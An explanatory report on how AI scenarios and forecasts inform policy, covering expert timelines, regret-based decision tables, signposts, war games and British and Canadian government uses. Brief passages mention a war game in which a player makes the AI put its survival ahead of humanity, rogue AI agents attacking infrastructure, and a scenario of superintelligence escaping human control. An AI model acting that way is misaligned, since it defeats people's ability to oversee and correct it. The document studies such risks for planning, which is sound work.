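The invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine by supplying a cause. AI scenarios also supply causes, so they are useful for understanding how an outcome could happen but unreliable for judging how likely it is. Readers can reduce this bias by estimating the outcome's probability before they read the scenario.

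### Should scenario writers give probabilities?

The Centre considered giving its scenarios likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and think about the decisions that lead to it. Hobbs and colleagues think the evidence is too uncertain to assign likelihoods. The Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its report. It distinguishes risk, which people can calculate, from deep uncertainty, where even the range of outcomes is unknown and more data won't resolve the uncertainty.

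This caution about probabilities is practical, because a ministry that reads that a scenario has a 10% chance may stop preparing for it, even if the damage would be enormous. A precise number can also make a guess look like a measurement.

Forecasters answer that nobody can avoid probabilities because, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out, every decision already contains an implicit forecast. Suppose a £10 million programme would prevent £200 million of damage in a take-off and would otherwise be useless. On cost alone, it is worth funding if the chance of a take-off is above 5%. An official who rejects it is acting as if the chance were lower, and colleagues can't easily challenge that assumption without a published number.

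Scenario writers make such judgements themselves. The Government Office for Science replaced its old scenario of disappointing AI because events had made it look unlikely. New data therefore helped the office judge how likely a scenario was, even though it could not have calculated an exact probability. Its claim about deep uncertainty is more convincing for questions such as how a superintelligent AI would behave, where no one has relevant experience.

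The strongest argument against relying on the numbers is the forecasters' record. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute), the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute soon concluded that this substantially underestimated progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to the one on fluid flow in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

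The experts put the chance at 60%, so the mathematics forecast wasn't exactly wrong, but they had allowed 15 years for something that took about one. Together with the programming forecast, this suggests that the panel underestimates the speed of technical progress. It is weaker evidence about the panel's forecasts of economic or political change, which may well lag behind technical progress.

One compromise is to give probabilities to milestones instead of whole scenarios. The Foresight Institute and the forecasting site Metaculus turned important events in the Tool AI and d/acc pathways into separate questions. Readers can then see which parts of a scenario forecasters doubt, while the scenario still shows how the parts fit together.

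### What the expert panel expects

The best-known figures on the speed of AI progress come from LEAP's 2025 survey, and people have often misreported them. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) correctly reports that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario, and 28% to say "slow progress". That leaves 49% for "moderate progress". In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer.

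*Introducing LEAP* originally presented the figures as the chances of each scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objected that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% for the rapid scenario. So would an expert who saw a 20% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel would call it rapid. The institute accepted that its wording needed correcting. The figures are still some guide to what experts expected, but they can't be read directly as probabilities. They also don't distinguish rapid progress from superintelligence, because panellists would have to call both "rapid".

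A later survey, from April and May 2026, asked about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

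The panel has raised its expectations. In the summer of 2025, 38% of the experts thought AI would most likely be the technology of the century by 2040, comparable to electricity. Nine months later, 53% of the same experts did. They also predicted that the 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Other accounts put it at about four hours.

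### Individual forecasts in late 2026

Several well-known observers expect much faster progress than the panel did in the spring, but they are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | What must happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert (spring 2026) | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats top professionals at affordable cost | 80% before 2100; 2050 if it happens |
| Scott Alexander (June) | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 |
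| Dwarkesh Patel (November) | AI is at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project (November) | AI could automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg (November) | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil (November) | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (November) | The same | Over 50% before 2029 |

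Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave this provisional estimate on 25 November, according to Digg. He uses "minimal AGI" to mean an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. That is a much lower bar than beating top professionals in every occupation, so Legg and LEAP's experts disagree less than the dates suggest. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives his estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* and expects a long delay before employers use such AI. He sees only a 50% chance that it will be doing even half of these jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them.

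Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, had argued for a year and a half that AI was less useful because it couldn't learn on the job. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026) quotes the 2030 prediction, and Patel calls the same expectation "superintelligence" in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* that Patel thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers sooner, within a couple of years and possibly within months. Patel gives no probabilities, so the predictions are hard to compare with Legg's.

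Erdil and Kokotajlo answered the same question, so definitions don't explain the gap between their forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. But both thought that probabilities of 20% and 50% were not hugely different, and that either was high enough for society to need a serious plan. Erdil predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. They should therefore know within about a year whose forecast is closer.

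Whether a forecast comes true can depend on small differences in wording. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, a US export-control order suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

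The November forecasts also share much of their evidence. The AI Futures Project names METR's report on Anthropic as its most important source. According to Zvi, Lifland's median date for an AI that could take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027 after the report. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up in Anthropic's progress were a factor of 1.3 to 3. If it were only 1.3, the case for a take-off in 2027 would be much weaker.

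Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company removed the most important evidence from the published version to keep it from competitors. Outsiders can't check how well the data support the estimate, so several forecasters who moved their dates after reading it should not count as independent confirmations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most worried, agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

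## How are the scenarios used to choose policy?

Officials must choose policies while forecasters still disagree about when AI might automate its own development. Scenarios can help officials find policies that would work whichever forecaster turns out to be right. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends this approach to people trying to prevent existential catastrophes, because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods produce reliable predictions.

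### Testing a policy in each future

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises to British departments, including a stress test. In the stress test, officials imagine they are in one scenario and ask what would help or hinder their policy, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change to keep the policy working. They then do the same for the other scenarios.

Suppose a health ministry plans to cut hospitals' administrative staff because it expects AI to take over their work. The plan might succeed in Augmented Growth. But hospitals could run short of staff in Slow Burn, where AI is less autonomous, and cyberattacks could shut down their systems in Open Frontier. Hospitals would cope better in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier if the ministry kept enough trained staff to book appointments by hand.

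In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to identify the steps that would lead to it, separating what Britain controls from what it can only influence. The method suits goals such as an international agreement, which a department can't reach just by adapting to events.

The third exercise deals with shocks, such as a policy that fails or a trend that stops. In one of the office's examples, government and leading AI companies agree on safety checks, but the checks fail because nobody can test a general-purpose AI on everything it might do. Officials can then write a contingency plan setting out who would take charge and what powers they would need.

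Under the harder test proposed in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, anyone who recommends a policy should be able to write a plausible story in which it solves the main problem. A law that makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause might prevent harm in a story about criminal misuse, but in *AI 2027* the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect OpenBrain's decision to keep using Agent-4 or stop. Passing the test doesn't show that a policy is good, since an author can usually find some future that suits it.

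### Robust decision making

In an ordinary cost–benefit analysis, an analyst estimates how likely each future is and picks the policy with the best average result. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems where people can't agree on those probabilities. Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the approach in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*.

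Analysts start with a proposed policy and use a computer model to test how it performs in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They then use statistical software to find the conditions under which it fails, revise the policy to cope with those conditions, and run the model again. Officials can wait until then to judge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to be worth preventing.

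Water agencies in the American West have used the method to find out how dry the climate would have to become before their plans failed. They could do this because they have detailed models of rivers and reservoirs. Nobody has a comparable model of how licensing AI developers would affect AI progress or relations with China. AI policymakers therefore usually have to rely on a few narrative scenarios and experts' judgements of how a policy would fare in each.

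### A worked example

Suppose a government can afford only one of three policies. It could build a national frontier model, require developers to get a licence before training the most powerful models, or strengthen defences against hacking and dangerous diseases. The scores below, from 0 to 10, are invented, and the example assumes that exactly one scenario happens.

| Policy | Plateau | Take-off | Consolidation | Arms race | Diplomacy | Largest regret |
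|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National frontier model | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Licensing | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Cyber and biological resilience | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

A policy's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score any policy gets there. Resilience has its largest regret, 3, in diplomacy, where it scores 6 and licensing scores 9. Licensing has its largest regret, 4, in plateau, and the national model has a regret of 5 in diplomacy. A cautious government that wants to keep its largest regret small would choose resilience. It would make the same choice if it wanted a score of at least 5 in every scenario.

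A government that is willing to use probabilities might choose differently. Suppose the four scenarios other than diplomacy are equally likely. Licensing then scores 4.25 on average across those four, and resilience scores 5.5. If the probability of diplomacy is p, the expected score is 4.25(1 − p) + 9p for licensing and 5.5(1 − p) + 6p for resilience. Licensing has the higher expected score when p is above 1.25 ÷ 4.25, or about 29%.

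Two officials who put the chance of diplomacy at 5% and 25% can therefore agree on resilience without settling their dispute. If one of them instead puts it at 40%, they will prefer different policies, because at that probability licensing has an expected score of 6.15 and resilience 5.7.

The cautious rule uses no probabilities, but leaving a scenario out amounts to treating it as impossible. If the government drops the plateau scenario because it thinks progress won't stall, the largest regret for licensing falls from 4 to 2, and licensing becomes the cautious choice. Officials can often manage without precise probabilities, but they still have to judge which scenarios are likely enough to include.

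### Signposts that trigger a change of course

The government could also strengthen resilience now and switch to licensing if states begin to agree on limits. If the delay lowered this plan's score in the diplomacy scenario from 9 to 7, its largest regret across the five scenarios would be 2, which is lower than for any of the three policies alone.

To know when to switch, the government needs signposts, which are observable events or measurements that make one scenario more likely than another. Suppose it puts the chance of the diplomacy scenario at 20%, and then the US and China jointly test chip monitoring. If such a test is twice as likely in the diplomacy scenario as in each of the others, the chance rises to 33%, which is enough to favour licensing. An event equally likely in every scenario would leave the chance at 20%, however dramatic it was.

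Signposts also have to appear early enough for governments to act. The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 35-fold in three years. A parliament that starts drafting a law when the signpost appears will probably be too late. It could instead pass the law in advance and have it take effect when an independent body confirms that AI has reached a stated threshold.

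### War games

In a war game, people play governments, companies and sometimes the AI, and respond to each other's moves. This tests whether a policy still works when opponents look for ways around it.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large numbers of cyberattacks. The government had publicly funded the model's developer, and ministers could put pressure on the company only by admitting their own mistake. They lost that leverage when a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

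The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They concluded that governments should agree beforehand on thresholds for a crisis. They also wanted governments to be able to test models themselves, because in the game they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an American game in which players advised the President during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI, so they gave priority to identifying attackers quickly, making critical infrastructure more resilient and writing a detailed response plan in advance. In a later RAND game about a biological crisis, players also preferred resilience to containing the AI, according to ThinkTankWeekly's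 *Infinite Potential* (2026).

The design of these games probably favours resilience. Play begins after attackers have started using AI or the AI is out of control, so the players can't prevent the crisis by licensing developers. The games are therefore better evidence of what governments lack in an emergency than of how to divide a budget between prevention and defence.

The AI Futures Project's game starts earlier, before AI becomes superhuman. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Adler describes playing the AI in a group of about a dozen people. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace described in *AI 2027*. A dice roll set the AI's values, and Adler had to put the AI's survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would make better plans, so the game would be weak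 evidence that people could win.

Other groups have adapted the format to their own questions. Intelligence Rising, described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), usually has four teams representing governments and AI companies, and takes four to five hours. *AGI animals wargame* describes a version of the *AI 2027* game in which animal advocates, food companies, funders and AI laboratories negotiated in four rounds.

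The AI Futures Project values such games because each player pursues the interests of a role, which exposes plans that work only if everyone cooperates. One reader objected that real leaders often act from ego or whim. A player can imitate an impulsive president, but the result depends heavily on who plays. Organisers can run a game many times to see which problems recur, but they can't treat the share of games that end badly as the probability of a bad outcome, because the rules fix how fast AI improves.

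### What governments have done with the scenarios

The best-documented use is in Britain. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its first set of scenarios to test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand. Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the second set. The office wants all departments to use the second set as a common starting point. It mostly gives them questions to answer and leaves the choice of policy to them. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Global Government Forum, 2026) lists these questions as six recommended actions.

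The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios to its own work. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it thought Britain's main decisions were about how to use such AI. It therefore kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future and compared their effects on patients, staff and equality. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists to look for mistakes.

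The department left out the two slower scenarios, which made it harder to notice plans that would fail if AI fell short of expectations, such as the staff cuts in the hospital example. The case study also doesn't name a policy that the department changed. Departments often keep advice to ministers private, so the scenarios may have had effects that outsiders can't see.

The OECD's trajectories fed into the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Hobbs and colleagues ask governments to consider all four trajectories but don't tell them what to do about each. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations either. The European war games drew on the Safety Report, so this work reached senior officials, who came to their own conclusions about preparing for a crisis.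 There is no public sign yet that any of the three governments has adopted the thresholds the players wanted.

In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, divides the resulting proposals into "no regrets" policies, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter most in one particular scenario. The "no regrets" policies include better cyber defences, support for displaced workers and protection for whistleblowers. The table gives examples of "necessary bets".

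| Scenario for 2030 | Example of a necessary bet |
|---|---|
| AI stalls | Remove rules that hold back adoption |
| AI is advanced but falls short of AGI | Agree on international limits to automation, if needed |
| Several superintelligences are under human control | Coordinate their use to prevent war |
| One superintelligence is under human control | Stop a single faction from taking it over |
| Superintelligence escapes human control | Be able to prevent anyone from building it until it is safe |

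Governments would normally prepare the bets and wait to see which ones they needed. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think they may have to carry out both kinds of policy as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and the downsides of acting now are small compared with those of a catastrophe. This argument is convincing for research and emergency planning, but less so for the first two bets in the table, because a government that removes obstacles to adoption may later find it harder to limit automation.

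The workshop has entered the Canadian debate. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* cites it as concluding that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman AI within five years. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that their workshop report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of every participant, so it isn't evidence of government policy. Policy Horizons Canada is a federal foresight body whose staff helped run the workshop. Its *Foresight on AI* (2026) offers officials four more scenarios for questioning their assumptions. Neither the Network's paper nor *Foresight on AI* identifies a decision that the workshop changed.

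The clearest change of mind was at the AI Futures Project itself. While writing a story about what the American government should do, its staff wanted the United States and China to pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. They realised that much of the technology for checking such a pause didn't exist, so earlier in the story they added an emergency programme to develop it. They also changed their own policy priorities. Writing a scenario can therefore expose a gap in a plan, though a small research group can change its plan much more easily than a government can.

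### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Most of the direct evidence on how scenarios affect decisions comes from outside AI. In a 2017 experiment by Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues, people chose a strategy for managing a fishery. Those given scenarios were more likely than those given forecasts to choose strategies that worked under a wide range of conditions, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. In field experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues had experts judge long-term transport investments in several scenarios. The experts' overall confidence didn't change, but they came to prefer more flexible investments.

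These studies support the claim that scenarios make people choose more robust or flexible policies, but they don't show that those policies later produced better results. Comparing organisations that use scenarios with those that don't is difficult because well-run organisations may be more likely to plan ahead. A government could get better evidence by giving scenarios to some policy teams, chosen at random, and having outside reviewers look for weaknesses in every team's plan.

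Critics worry that vivid stories mislead, partly because of the conjunction fallacy. The AI Futures Project accepts that writers can become attached to one story, or feel sure of it without understanding the steps they glossed over. It recommends writing several stories with different starting points and asking outsiders to look for gaps. This should help, but busy ministers may read only the most dramatic story. The greater attention to worst cases seen in the fishery experiment could also be a drawback if it leads a government to spend heavily on an implausible disaster.

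Authors also decide which futures readers see. Three of the five main scenarios at the Canadian workshop involve superintelligence by 2030, because the organisers wanted to draw attention to neglected risks. A policy that works in "most scenarios" may therefore just reflect the authors' concerns. Stories about a race might also help to start one. Authors can reply that every analysis is selective, and that they publish their assumptions so others can challenge them. Officials can protect themselves by testing a policy against scenario sets from several organisations and checking whether removing one scenario changes their choice, as it did in the worked example.

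Another problem arises when a set of scenarios leaves out policy, as the British one does on purpose. A department can see how its plan would fare in an arms race, but not whether the plan would make one more likely. This matters little for hospital staffing, but much more for a large country considering a national AI project or a treaty.

Using the invented scores, if diplomacy has a 20% chance whatever the government does, resilience has an expected score of 5.6 and licensing has 5.2. But licensing at home might persuade other countries to negotiate. If it raised the chance of diplomacy from 20% to more than about 28%, licensing would be the better choice. A stress test with fixed scenarios would miss this benefit, so officials should separately ask how a policy might change the likelihood of each scenario. They can explore possible reactions in a war game, but they will still have to estimate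 how much the policy would change the odds.
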